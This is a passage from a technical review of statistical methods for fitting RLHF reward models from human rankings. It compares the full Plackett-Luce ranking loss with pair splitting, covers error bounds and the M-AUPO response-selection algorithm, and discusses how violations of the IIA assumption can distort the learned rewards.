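Because the rewards are nearly equal, each pick removes a response at random, so the remaining responses are still independent draws. Dividing the total information by C/2, the information in one pair, gives the equivalent number of independent pairs. This number is 2(K − H_K) for a full ranking and 2(K − 1)/K for a winner-only choice.

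For pair splitting, we need the sandwich. A ranking contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each pair has curvature 1/4, and the squared feature difference of two independent draws averages 2C. The curvature is therefore A = K(K − 1)C/4. The push on each response is its expected rank minus its actual rank. In a random ranking, the variance of a rank is (K² − 1)/12, and the ranks always add up to the same total, which makes the variance of the whole push M = K(K² − 1)C/12. The information left after splitting is

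A M⁻¹ A = [3K(K − 1)/(4(K + 1))] C.

The efficiency of pair splitting is this amount divided by the information in the full ranking:

3K(K − 1) / [4(K + 1)(K − H_K)].

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent pairs, fitted whole | Worth in independent pairs, after splitting | Worth of a winner-only choice | Efficiency of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.964 |
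| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 | 0.939 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 1.71 | 0.893 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 | 0.875 |

The number of pairs in a ranking grows with the square of K, but each added response adds less than two pairs' worth of information. For example, going from eight responses to nine adds eight pairs but only 1.78 pairs' worth of information. If the labeler picks only the best response, that choice carries less than two pairs' worth of information, no matter how many responses they read. A later section covers whether a longer ranking is worth the labeler's time.

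By this calculation, the 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in InstructGPT's rankings carry as much information as 127,000 to 407,000 independent pairs.

The choice of loss function matters much less than the feedback format. A developer who splits rankings into pairs needs about 14% more rankings to match the full-ranking estimator with nine responses, and about 6% more with four. Asking only for the best of nine responses instead of a full ranking loses 86% of the information.

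### The cost of treating pairs as independent

Splitting rankings into pairs loses little accuracy, but it can lead a developer to overstate how accurate the estimates are. If the developer treats the pairs as independent, the calculated variance is A⁻¹/n, but the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times as large.

This factor comes from pairs that share a response. In a random ranking, the results "a beats b" and "a beats c" have a correlation of 1/3, while pairs with no response in common are uncorrelated. If a's K − 1 results were independent, the variance of its number of wins would be (K − 1)/4. But each result has a correlation of 1/3 with the other K − 2, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (K − 2)/3, or (K + 1)/3. For rankings of four, the true variance is 1.67 times the reported one. For rankings of nine, it is 3.33 times the reported one, so a correct confidence interval is 1.8 times as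 wide.

With winner-only feedback, splitting the choice into K − 1 pairs loses no information near equal rewards, because it pushes the winner up by (K − 1)/2 and each loser down by 1/2, both K/2 times as much as the softmax loss does. The variance is still wrong by a factor of K/2 if the developer treats the pairs as independent. For example, the 9,432 pairs that researchers made from 3,144 four-way choices in the Community Alignment data would carry as much information as 4,716 independent pairs.

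### The Wilcoxon and Savage tests

Pair splitting is less efficient because it scores places differently from the full-ranking loss. With nine equally good responses, pair splitting pushes the rewards by 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4 from first place to last. The full-ranking loss pushes them by 0.89, 0.76, 0.62, 0.45, 0.25, 0.00, −0.33, −0.83 and −1.83. The steps between neighboring places are all equal under pair splitting but get larger toward the bottom under the full-ranking loss. When the rewards are nearly equal, the efficiency of pair splitting is the squared correlation between the two lists, which gives the same numbers as the formula above.

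Statisticians used these two lists of scores long before RLHF to test whether one group of items lasts longer than another. The Wilcoxon test adds up the ranks of one group, which corresponds to the evenly spaced scores. The Savage test adds up scores that match the full-ranking loss. When the alarms that produce a PL ranking ring at a slightly higher rate in one group, the Savage scores are the best possible for detecting the difference, and the Wilcoxon test has an efficiency of 3/4 relative to the Savage test in large samples.

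The 3/4 is the squared correlation between the Wilcoxon and Savage scores. Let u run from 0 for first place to 1 for last. The Wilcoxon score is 1/2 − u, with variance 1/12, and the Savage score is 1 + ln(1 − u), with variance 1. Their covariance is 1/4, so the squared correlation is (1/16)/(1/12) = 3/4. The efficiency of pair splitting falls toward this value as rankings get longer, but is still 0.875 with nine responses.

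The Savage scores have an advantage because the noise is Gumbel. If each response's score had logistic noise instead, evenly spaced scores would be best for small differences, and the Savage test would have an efficiency of 3/4. The gain from the full-ranking loss therefore depends on how well the PL model holds.

Khetan and Oh propose splitting rankings into groups larger than pairs, to trade computing time against accuracy. Any three items from a PL ranking also follow a PL model, so a developer could split a ranking of nine into its 84 triples and fit PL to each. When rewards are nearly equal, the same calculation gives this method an efficiency of 0.93, compared with 0.875 for pairs. Splitting is more useful for partial orders, whose exact likelihood can take a lot of computation, than for complete rankings, whose full loss takes little.

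### Rankings of different lengths

The efficiencies in the table assume that every ranking has the same length, but InstructGPT's rankings varied in length. Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs gave every ranking the same weight, although a ranking of nine items carries about three times as much information as a ranking of four.

If every pair from a ranking of K responses has weight c, the curvature becomes c times A and the variance of the push becomes c² times M. To find the efficiency, we add each of these over all the ranking lengths and then form the sandwich. If each length from four to nine were equally common and rewards were nearly equal, equally weighted pairs would have an efficiency of 86% relative to the full-ranking estimator. Dividing by the number of pairs would lower this to 78%. The best weight for each pair is proportional to 1/(K + 1), which would give 89%.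 The InstructGPT team may have had other reasons for dividing, such as keeping the size of training updates steady.

### When rewards are far apart

The numbers change when rewards are unequal, as in the running example with worths of 4, 2 and 1. Each response has its own reward, and the ranking is compared with independent pairs spread evenly over the three possible pairings.

| Reward gap | Worth of one ranking in pairs | Efficiency of splitting | True variance relative to the variance for independent pairs |
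|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2.54 | 0.989 | 1.19 |
| a and c | 2.41 | 0.955 | 1.30 |
| b and c | 2.33 | 0.926 | 1.39 |
| Any two, if all rewards are equal | 2.33 | 0.964 | 1.33 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses almost no information about the gap between the two best responses. For the gap between the two worst, it loses twice as much as it does when all the responses are equally good. The weakest response rarely wins a pair, but when it is ranked first, it wins both of its pairs. Splitting counts these wins as two separate upsets, although one lucky impression produced both.

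Longer rankings make this effect stronger. Take one response that is far worse than K − 1 equally good ones, and let ε be its small chance of beating any one of them. The full ranking carries εH_{K−1} of information about how much worse that response is. For pair splitting, the curvature is (K − 1)ε and the variance of the push is K(K − 1)ε/2, so its efficiency is 2(K − 1)/(K·H_{K−1}). That is 82% with four responses and 65% with nine, and the latter is below the 75% limit for equal rewards. For one response that is far better than the rest, the efficiency of splitting approaches 100%. A developer who mainly wants to rank the best responses correctly therefore has less to gain from the full-ranking loss than one who needs accurate scores for bad responses.

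The rewards in Zhu and colleagues' simulation were also far from equal. With their normal distributions, the reward gap between two responses has a standard deviation of about 2.4, and a gap of that size gives the higher-reward response odds of more than 11 to 1. The table for nearly equal rewards therefore doesn't show how large the lead in their simulation should be.

The calculation also holds only if the developer draws the responses independently. If the developer deliberately shows labelers two very different responses with similar rewards, that pair can carry much more than C/2.

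### Results for separate worths and sparse comparisons

Han and Xu study a different setting, in which each ranking covers a few items from a large collection of N. The items may have unequal worths, and the rankings may differ in length. They analyze pair splitting and marginal likelihoods, their term for likelihoods that use the PL probability of only the first few picks. Using just the first pick gives the likelihood for winner-only feedback, and using all the picks gives the likelihood for the full ranking.

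Their convergence result, mentioned earlier, holds for all of these estimators and applies to the largest error among the N rewards. It holds even if most combinations of items are never ranked. If all sets of a given size are equally likely to appear, the number of rankings per item only has to grow slightly faster than the cube of log N.

They also prove that the error in each item's reward approaches a normal distribution, and they give its variance when the worths are unequal. For the marginal likelihoods, the information about an item is the sum of p(1 − p) over every pick at which the item is still available, where p is its chance of being chosen at that pick. Each further pick therefore reduces the variance. For pair splitting, the variance is given by a sandwich formula whose middle part depends only on the probability that an item beats two others at once, minus the product of the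 two pairwise probabilities.

In their simulations, rewards lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the largest worth was at most 2.7 times the smallest. The table shows results for rankings of five items, with N = 1,000 and about 39,800 rankings. The last two columns compare the information implied by the reported standard errors with the value calculated for equal rewards.

| Estimator | Average standard error | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true reward | Information relative to the full ranking | Calculation for equal rewards |
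|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.234 | 94.3% | 28% | 29% |
| Top two | 0.166 | 94.9% | 56% | 57% |
| Pair splitting | 0.130 | 94.9% | 91% | 92% |
| Full ranking | 0.124 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |

The close match in the last two columns shows that the simple calculation is accurate when worths differ by a factor of about two. Support for the theory itself comes from the intervals, which contained the true reward about as often as they should. The match can't test the theory, because Han and Xu computed the standard errors from their own formulas. In a related simulation, the full-ranking estimator had the smallest average error, but pair splitting came closer to the truth in about one run in five, so a single dataset can easily fail to show an advantage of a few percent.

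Han and Xu recommend pair splitting for calculating standard errors because its formula took 7 seconds in this simulation, compared with 143 seconds for the full-ranking formula. They applied it to 6,328 Hong Kong horse races with 4 to 14 runners. The top horse had an estimated reward of 5.66 (95% interval 4.81 to 6.50) and the runner-up had 5.42 (3.32 to 7.52), so we can't tell from these races which horse was better. For evenly matched fields of 14, treating the pairs as independent would have understated the variances by a factor of five and made such a lead look more certain than it was.

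The normal approximation needs stronger conditions than convergence does. Even when all sets are equally likely, the proof requires the number of rankings per item to grow faster than the eighth power of log N, which is over five million for 1,000 items. The approximation worked in simulations with about 200 rankings per item, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

Uneven data are a more practical problem. In another simulation, Han and Xu placed 30 of 300 items in a small group. As they added rankings within that group, the 95% intervals for its items contained the true reward much less often, for both the full-ranking and the pair-splitting estimator. The extra rankings shrank the calculated standard errors, but each item's estimate also depends on estimates for the other items, which had not improved as quickly.

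The normality proof also requires that no two items appear together in a large share of their rankings. A typical RLHF dataset violates this condition completely, because each response appears in only one ranking, so any two responses ranked together are always together. The theorem suits a fixed set of items that people rank repeatedly in different combinations. Zhu and colleagues' theorem fits RLHF better because it lets responses share feature weights, but it keeps the number of weights fixed as the number of rankings grows. InstructGPT's reward model had far more parameters than there were ranked prompts, so neither variance formula is exact for it.

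## Error bounds for a finite number of rankings

The variance formulas in the previous section are accurate when the number of rankings is large, but a developer can't use them to work out how many rankings are enough. A finite-sample bound applies to any number of rankings, or to any number above a stated minimum. The developer chooses a small chance of failure, δ, and the bound gives a value that the error will not exceed with probability at least 1 − δ. Researchers also prove lower bounds, which give an error that no method can beat on every problem of a certain kind.

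These guarantees are less precise than the variance formulas because they must hold for the least favorable rewards, and their proofs usually replace complicated quantities with simpler, larger ones. Most bounds also contain a constant that nobody has calculated. They are therefore most useful for showing how the error changes with the number of rankings, features or responses, although the results for longer rankings show that even this use can be misleading.

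### Two measures of error

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with true weights θ* and estimated weights θ̂. Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the weights with a data-weighted norm:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ = √[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)].

Here Σ is the average of (φⱼ − φₖ)(φⱼ − φₖ)ᵀ over all pairs in all the rankings, where φⱼ and φₖ are the features of the two responses in a pair. The norm is therefore the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward gaps over the pairs that labelers compared.

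In the running example, the true reward gaps are 0.69 for a over b, 0.69 for b over c and 1.39 for a over c. If a reward model estimates 0.90, 0.60 and 1.50, its errors are 0.21, −0.09 and 0.11, and the norm is about 0.15.

These errors would not affect a policy that always writes the response with the highest estimated reward, because the model still ranks a first. The suboptimality gap is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response the policy writes, averaged over prompts. If the reward model ranked b above a on one prompt in ten and made no other mistakes, the gap would be 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07.

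### Zhu and colleagues' bounds

For n rankings of K responses with d features, Zhu and colleagues prove the following bounds, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

Full ranking: ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √[K⁴(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²]

Pair splitting: ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √[(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²]

C is an unspecified constant, and B is the limit on the length of the weight vector. The norm uses Σ with a small number λ added to its diagonal, so it also covers weights that can't be estimated from the comparisons. If all the weights can be estimated from the comparisons, λ can be zero.

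The number γ is small when rewards can be far apart. For pair splitting, γ is the least information any pair can carry, which is p(1 − p) at the largest reward gap that the limits on features and weights allow. For the full-ranking estimator, γ is even smaller.

Both bounds are proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many rankings would halve them. The full-ranking bound also has K⁴ under the square root, so it grows with K², while the pair-splitting bound has no such factor. Moving from rankings of four responses to rankings of nine would make the full-ranking bound about five times as large, and a developer would need about 26 times as many rankings to bring it back to its original value.

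More responses per ranking can't make the problem much harder. A developer with rankings of nine responses could ignore five of them, and the order of the other four would still follow the same Plackett-Luce model.

Zhu and colleagues say the full-ranking bound is "likely to be loose" in its dependence on K, and they attribute its apparent disadvantage to their proof. They treat K as a small constant because people have trouble comparing many items at once. Both bounds then have order √(d/n). Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had proved a lower bound of the same order for pairs, so for small K the error's dependence on n and d can be improved only a little.

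At least part of the difference comes from the proof, as the case K = 2 shows. With only two responses, the estimators are identical, so their errors are too. But the full-ranking formula still has the factor K² = 4, and γ differs between the two formulas. If the largest possible reward gap is 2, the full-ranking formula is 23 times the pair-splitting formula, ignoring the unspecified constants.

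We can also compare the bounds with the actual errors in large samples. The previous section gave the number of independent pairs a ranking is worth when rewards are nearly equal. Dividing 1 by the square root of that number gives the ranking's error relative to that of a single pair. We calculated the last two columns below in this way, and they are not published findings.

| Responses ranked | Growth of the full-ranking bound through K² | Growth of the pair-splitting bound | Actual error, full ranking | Actual error, pair splitting |
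|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 20 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

As K grows, the full-ranking bound rises while the estimator's error falls. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so a larger bound does not mean a worse estimator. Proving that the full-ranking estimator is worse would require showing that its error must exceed the upper bound for pair splitting. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the full-ranking estimator has the smaller large-sample variance.

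The bounds are also too large to use as error estimates. Suppose a reward has 2,048 features, its largest possible gap is 5, and the developer has 33,000 rankings, about as many as InstructGPT used. With C set to 1, the pair-splitting bound is about 37, but the error cannot exceed 10 because the estimated and true gaps both lie between −5 and 5.

### Why a good fit does not guarantee a good policy

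A reward estimate that is accurate on the compared pairs can still lead to a bad policy. If few comparisons include a certain kind of response, its estimated reward may be far too high, and a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimate, will choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses where the greedy policy's expected suboptimality gap is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

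A pessimistic policy avoids this. The developer considers all the weights within the error bound instead of relying on a single estimate. For each policy, the developer finds the lowest average reward that any of these weights would give it, then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. In the same four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's suboptimality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

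The pessimistic policy has guarantees with both estimators, but only if the data cover the features of the best responses well enough. The exact method is hard to apply to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting policy serves a similar purpose.

### Bounds for separate worths

Earlier researchers studied items that each have their own worth, with no shared features. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) ask how many rankings are needed to estimate N such worths. To provide n rankings of K items each, people read nK items in total, counting repeats. Hajek and colleagues prove that nK must be at least of order N for the average error per item to become small, however the developer assigns the items.

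They also prove that order N log N is enough if the developer assigns items at random. This holds for the full-ranking estimator, for pair splitting, and for a simpler method that splits each ranking into pairs with no items in common, so a ranking of nine gives only four pairs. These pairs are independent, but the method discards most of the ranking.

The number of items read therefore matters more than how the developer groups them. In these results, 100 rankings of ten items count the same as 500 pairs, because both involve 1,000 readings. Longer rankings still improve the constant. Hajek and colleagues show that, for a given number of readings, the smallest possible worst-case squared error of an unbiased estimator is proportional to at least

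1 / (1 − H_K/K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

The quantity 1/(1 − H_K/K) is 4 for pairs, 2.1 for rankings of four, 1.5 for rankings of nine, and close to 1 for very long rankings. This agrees with the previous section's calculation, because a full ranking contains K − H_K information, or 1 − H_K/K for each of the K responses read.

Hajek and colleagues tested this on 1,024 simulated items. They generated complete rankings and cut them into shorter rankings of equal length, so that the total number of readings stayed the same. When all items were equally good, the squared error with pairs was about four times the error with complete rankings, as the formula predicts. When rewards were spread between −2 and 2, it was about six times the error with complete rankings.

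The upper bounds in this paper are also loose. For equally good items, the error bound has a constant of about 45 for the full-ranking estimator and 16 for pair splitting, even though the full-ranking estimator has the smaller error in large samples. Allowing rewards between −2 and 2, instead of requiring them all to be 0, multiplies the full-ranking bound by about 3,000. In simulations, Hajek and colleagues found that the error was much less sensitive to the range of rewards than the bound is.

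These results explain why RLHF depends on shared features. Each response usually appears in only one ranking, so n rankings of K responses contain N = nK different responses. If each response had a separate worth, adding prompts would add unknown worths as fast as it added data, and the average error would never approach zero. Zhu and colleagues' bounds avoid this problem because they depend on the number of features instead of the number of responses.

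Other kinds of shared structure can also help. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) ranks language models on several tasks from sparse pairwise comparisons. It assumes that a few underlying factors explain the models' scores across tasks, which reduces the number of comparisons needed for each task.

### Which items to compare

Shah and colleagues show that the choice of pairs can greatly affect the error when each item has its own worth. If people compare every pair equally often, or compare every item with one central item, the total squared error is of order N²/n. If they compare each item only with its neighbors in a chain, the worst-case error is at least of order N³/n, because estimating the gap between the two ends means adding up many uncertain gaps along the way.

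Shah and colleagues also extend their bounds to the case where people pick the best of K items. The error depends on the number of items and choices in the same way as for pairs, and K affects only the constant factor. They note that choosing the best value of K would require a more detailed analysis, partly because judgments may become noisier as people compare more items.

### Winner-only and top-m feedback

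Saha and Gopalan study an algorithm that shows K items at a time and uses each result to choose the next set. The algorithm must find an item nearly as good as the best one, meaning that it would beat the best item with probability greater than 1/2 − ε. It must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

With winner-only feedback, *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* proves that the number of choices needed in the worst case is of order

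(N/ε²) ln(1/δ).

This formula does not depend on K, so with 100 items, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 30,000 choices, up to a constant factor, whether people choose from two items or nine. A larger set tests more items at once, but each item wins less often because it has more competitors, and the two effects cancel out.

This agrees with the previous section's calculation that a winner-only choice among nearly equal responses gives less information than two pairs. Choosing from a larger set can therefore reduce the number of choices needed by at most half, and a bound that ignores constants does not show this reduction.

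Asking for a ranking of the best m items helps much more. The lower bound falls to (N/(mε²)) ln(1/δ), and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that match it up to logarithmic factors. In the example, ranking the top four would reduce 30,000 judgments to about 7,500. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reports the same m-fold reduction when the goal is to rank all the items rather than find a good one.

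The gain is only approximately m because later picks involve fewer alternatives. By the same calculation, a top-four list from nine nearly equal responses carries 3.9 times as much information as a winner-only choice.

A similar contrast appears when the goal is to identify a fixed number of the best items. According to *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022), Jang and colleagues (2017) found that the number of full rankings needed is proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of items in each ranking. The 2022 paper finds that the number of winner-only choices needed scales as 1 + 1/K. As K grows, 1/K approaches zero, while 1 + 1/K stays above 1.

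Winner-only feedback can do better when one item is clearly the best. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2019) give an algorithm that needs a number of choices proportional to Θ/K, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the reward gaps. Θ is the combined worth of the K best items, scaled so that the best item has worth 1.

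Suppose the best item has worth 1 and all the others have worth 0.01. Then Θ/K is 0.51 for pairs and 0.12 for sets of nine, so sets of nine need about a quarter as many choices, because one choice can show that the best item beats eight weak ones. If the others have worth 0.99 instead, Θ/K is about 0.99 in both cases, and larger sets give almost no advantage. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) also finds that the benefit of larger sets depends on how hard the items are to separate.

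### Choosing responses by optimal design

A developer can often generate many more responses than a labeler can rank. Optimal design methods choose which responses to show the labeler by estimating how much each possible comparison would reveal about the weights. D-optimal design, a common version, maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. A larger determinant means that the region of plausible weights has a smaller volume.

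*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing which questions to send to labelers when each question comes with K answers. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) studies a single prompt with N answers and how to choose which K of them a labeler should rank.

There are about 75 million ways to choose five answers from 100, so checking every set is impractical. DopeWolfe, an algorithm by Thekumparampil and colleagues, approximates the optimal design by checking a random sample of the sets at each step.

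Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that the error bounds for both methods grow with K³. By these bounds, longer rankings would be a disadvantage, even though they contain more information. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DopeWolfe's error fell as K grew, so its bound is probably loose too.

### How M-AUPO chooses responses

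Lee and colleagues developed an algorithm with a bound that improves as rankings get longer. They call it M-AUPO, short for Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that rankings follow the PL model. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm receives a random prompt and a list of N possible responses.
2. It selects up to K of these responses.
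3. The labeler ranks the selected responses.
4. The algorithm updates its estimate of the weights.

After T rounds, the final policy chooses the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

For the second step, the pair-splitting version gives each pair of responses a value:

v(i, j) = p(1 − p) × (φᵢ − φⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (φᵢ − φⱼ).

Here p is the estimated probability that i beats j, and H is the information collected so far, plus a small starting amount. A pair's value is high when the outcome is hard to predict and the earlier rankings give little information about the difference between the two responses. The "average uncertainty" in the algorithm's name is the sum of these values over all pairs in a set, divided by the number of responses in the set.

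The algorithm starts with the pair that has the highest value. It then adds whichever response raises the average per response most, and stops when it has K responses or when every remaining response would lower the average. Suppose a set has three responses and each of its three pairs has value 1, so the average is 3/3 = 1. A fourth response adds three pairs. If each is worth 0.4, the average would rise to 4.2/4 = 1.05, so the algorithm adds the response. If each is worth 0.2, the average would fall to 3.6/4 = 0.9, so the algorithm stops.

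The full-ranking version applies the same idea to each pick in a PL ranking. It measures how much the features of the remaining responses vary, again giving more weight to directions that the earlier rankings provide little information about. Because the remaining responses depend on picks the labeler has not made yet, the algorithm has to average over all the rankings the labeler might give.

For the fourth step, the algorithm uses either the full-ranking loss or the pair-splitting loss. After each round, it makes a small update for each pick or pair in the new ranking, using the slope and curvature of the loss. Because it does not refit all the earlier data, the computing time per round stays the same as the data grow.

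### M-AUPO's upper and lower bounds

Both versions have a suboptimality gap whose main term, apart from logarithmic factors, is at most of order

(d/T) √(1/|S₁| + 1/|S₂| + … + 1/|S_T|),

where |Sₜ| is the number of responses shown in round t. If the algorithm always shows K responses, this equals d/√(KT). Showing four times as many responses then halves the bound, just as four times as many rounds would.

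A larger K helps because of the selection rule. The policy's loss on a prompt depends on the uncertainty about one pair, the best response and the response the policy prefers. The algorithm starts with the most valuable pair and never lowers the average uncertainty, so the selected set's average is at least as high as that of the pair that determines the loss. The set's total uncertainty is K times its average, so the information from each ranking of K responses is at least K times that pair's uncertainty. Over T rounds, the algorithm can learn a total of at most about d, ignoring logarithms, so the uncertainty about the pair must shrink faster when K is larger.

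The main term also avoids the exponential dependence on reward size that appears in Zhu and colleagues' bounds through γ. Lee and colleagues treat the rounds with very uncertain reward gaps separately and prove that their number is limited. In the other rounds, the estimated gaps are close enough to the true ones that Lee and colleagues don't have to assume the worst possible value of p(1 − p).

These early rounds add a second term to the bound. It is d²/(κT), where κ = exp(−6B), for pair splitting and K⁴ times as large for the full-ranking version. This term shrinks faster than the main one as T grows, but it can be very large at first. With five features, five responses and B = 1, the main term for pair splitting becomes the larger one only after about 20 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound therefore can't explain an advantage of longer rankings after a few hundred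 rounds.

Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap below order d/(K√T). This is lower than their upper bound by a factor of √K, which is 2 for four responses and 3 for nine, though they describe the bounds as nearly matching. The bounds leave open whether the best possible error shrinks as 1/√K or as 1/K.

The information calculation suggests, but does not prove, that √K is correct and the lower bound is the loose one. The features have length at most 1, which limits how much information a single pick can carry. A ranking has K − 1 picks, so its information grows at most in proportion to K, and errors shrink with the square root of information.

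### Experiments with simulated labelers

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on artificial data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 possible responses per prompt. They ran 200 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs. With both losses, the suboptimality gap fell as K increased from 2 to 10.

Lee and colleagues then sampled 5,000 questions from each of two public datasets, TREC-DL, which has 100 candidate answers per question, and Nectar, which has seven. They ran 20,000 rounds and averaged the results over ten runs. A small language model, Gemma-2B, provided 2,048 features for each answer. A reward model based on Mistral-7B, rather than people, generated the rankings. They treated this model as the true reward and also used it to measure the suboptimality gap.

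The table compares M-AUPO with three other ways to choose responses: picking them at random, pairing the response that currently looks best with a random one, and DopeWolfe. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Artificial data, full-ranking loss, K = 5 | Artificial data, pair splitting, K = 5 | TREC-DL, K = 3 | Nectar, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Random set | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
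| Best response and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The numbers are losses averaged over all rounds, including the early ones, so they don't measure the final policy's suboptimality gap. Lee and colleagues also rescaled the TREC-DL and Nectar results to make the two datasets easier to compare. The reported average is about 24% lower with M-AUPO than with random selection on TREC-DL, and about 19% lower on Nectar.

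DopeWolfe was at a disadvantage in these tests because it was designed for a single prompt and can't use what it learns from one prompt on another. When Lee and colleagues tested a single prompt, DopeWolfe did slightly better than M-AUPO. But it was much slower, taking 331 seconds for 200 rounds on the artificial data with K = 10, compared with 1.3 seconds for the pair-splitting version of M-AUPO.

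Longer rankings helped on both real datasets, but M-AUPO did not always use the maximum length. With K = 7, it showed an average of 6.98 answers on TREC-DL and 4.76 on Nectar. Nectar has just seven answers per question, and adding the last few often lowered the average uncertainty. On the artificial data, with a limit of 50, M-AUPO showed about 20 answers.

These experiments provide good evidence that choosing responses carefully makes each ranking more useful when the labeler behaves as the model assumes, but they don't show how well people rank longer lists. They also count a ranking of seven responses as one round, the same as a single pair, even though seven responses would take a person longer to read and rank.

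### Why pair splitting did better than the full-ranking loss

On the artificial data, M-AUPO's gap was 0.02 with pair splitting and 0.04 with the full-ranking loss. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that the full-ranking estimator is more accurate, because the two papers compare different things.

Zhu and colleagues gave both estimators the same rankings, but in M-AUPO the choice of loss also changes which responses the labeler sees. The pair-splitting version can calculate the value of each set of responses exactly. The full-ranking version has to average over possible rankings, and Lee and colleagues approximated this average with only five simulated rankings. They attribute the full-ranking version's worse performance to the resulting errors.

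The other methods in the table support this explanation. Random selection doesn't need the approximation, and its results with the two losses differ by only 0.01. The method that pairs the best response with a random one also shows a difference of 0.01, even though the two losses are identical for pairs (K = 2), so a difference of this size can arise without any real advantage for either loss.

The updates also differ. A ranking of five responses leads to ten small steps with pair splitting but only four useful ones with the full-ranking loss. Zhu and colleagues' theorem concerns estimators that minimize their loss over all the data, but neither version finds the weights that do this.

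Lee and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why pair splitting worked well for InstructGPT. Pair splitting saves computation when an algorithm has to predict which responses would be most useful to rank, but InstructGPT's developers did not select responses this way. A developer who already has complete rankings can calculate the full-ranking loss exactly.

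## How human rankings depart from the model and what they cost to collect

The accuracy results in the last two sections mostly assume that labelers follow the PL model. If they don't, the full-ranking and pair-splitting estimators can converge to different rewards as more rankings are collected. Pair splitting converges to the rewards whose BTL probabilities best match how often each response ranks above each of the others. The full-ranking estimator converges to the rewards whose PL probabilities best match the picks at every stage. Unless we name a source, the fitted worths and information figures below are our own calculations.

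### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose two thirds of labelers prefer response a to response b, as PL predicts when a has worth 4 and b has worth 2. The developer then adds a′, a copy of a with one word replaced by a synonym. Under PL, a′ also has worth 4, so the model predicts that labelers will pick b as the best of the three with probability 2/10. But someone who prefers b to a should also prefer b to a′, so the share who pick b should stay at 1/3, with the other labelers divided between a and a′.

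The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's choice axiom. Transport researchers call it the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses a new color should not make drivers switch to the bus. In the Gumbel derivation, PL adds independent noise to the scores of a and a′, which gives the pair two chances at a high score, but a labeler's impressions of two nearly identical texts will be nearly identical.

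The damage depends on the type of feedback and how the developer fits the model to it. The table gives each copy's fitted worth relative to the other response, assuming that labelers order the two copies at random.

| Labelers who prefer the copied response | True odds in a pair | Winner-only fit | Pair splitting | Full-ranking fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |

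Winner-only feedback underrates a response that appears twice because the two copies split its votes. If 60% of labelers prefer that response, each copy gets 30% of the choices and the other response gets 40%, so the fit ranks the less popular response first. The full-ranking estimator overrates the copied response instead. After a labeler picks one copy, the other always comes second, and PL can fit this only by giving the copies a much higher worth than the first picks suggest. The fitted worths are a compromise between the first and second picks.

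Splitting full rankings into pairs gives the right answer because the extra copy doesn't change how anyone orders a and b. If the developer has only the winners and splits each choice into pairs, the odds are still 0.75, because the rule that justifies this split assumes IIA.

### How a reward model can learn the wrong preference

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that this problem gives language models perverse incentives. They study a population with two types of people, where each type likes one category of response and is indifferent between responses within a category. Labelers choose among responses generated by the starting policy, and the reward model is fitted to their choices with a softmax.

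When people choose among three or more responses, the reward model can favor the less popular of two categories. This happens whenever the share of people who like the popular category is smaller than that category's average share of the responses in sets containing both. For example, if the policy writes the popular category 80% of the time, that category makes up an average of 66% of the responses in mixed sets of four, so the reward model favors the other category if only 60% of people like the popular one. Training on responses from a policy that already writes what most people want can therefore produce a reward model that favors the opposite. Pairs avoid this problem because a mixed pair always contains one response from each category.

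As the dataset grows, the policy in their analysis ends up writing only the less popular kind. The outcome is this extreme partly because, in their setup, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy matters less with more data. The rewards are reversed regardless of how that penalty is set.

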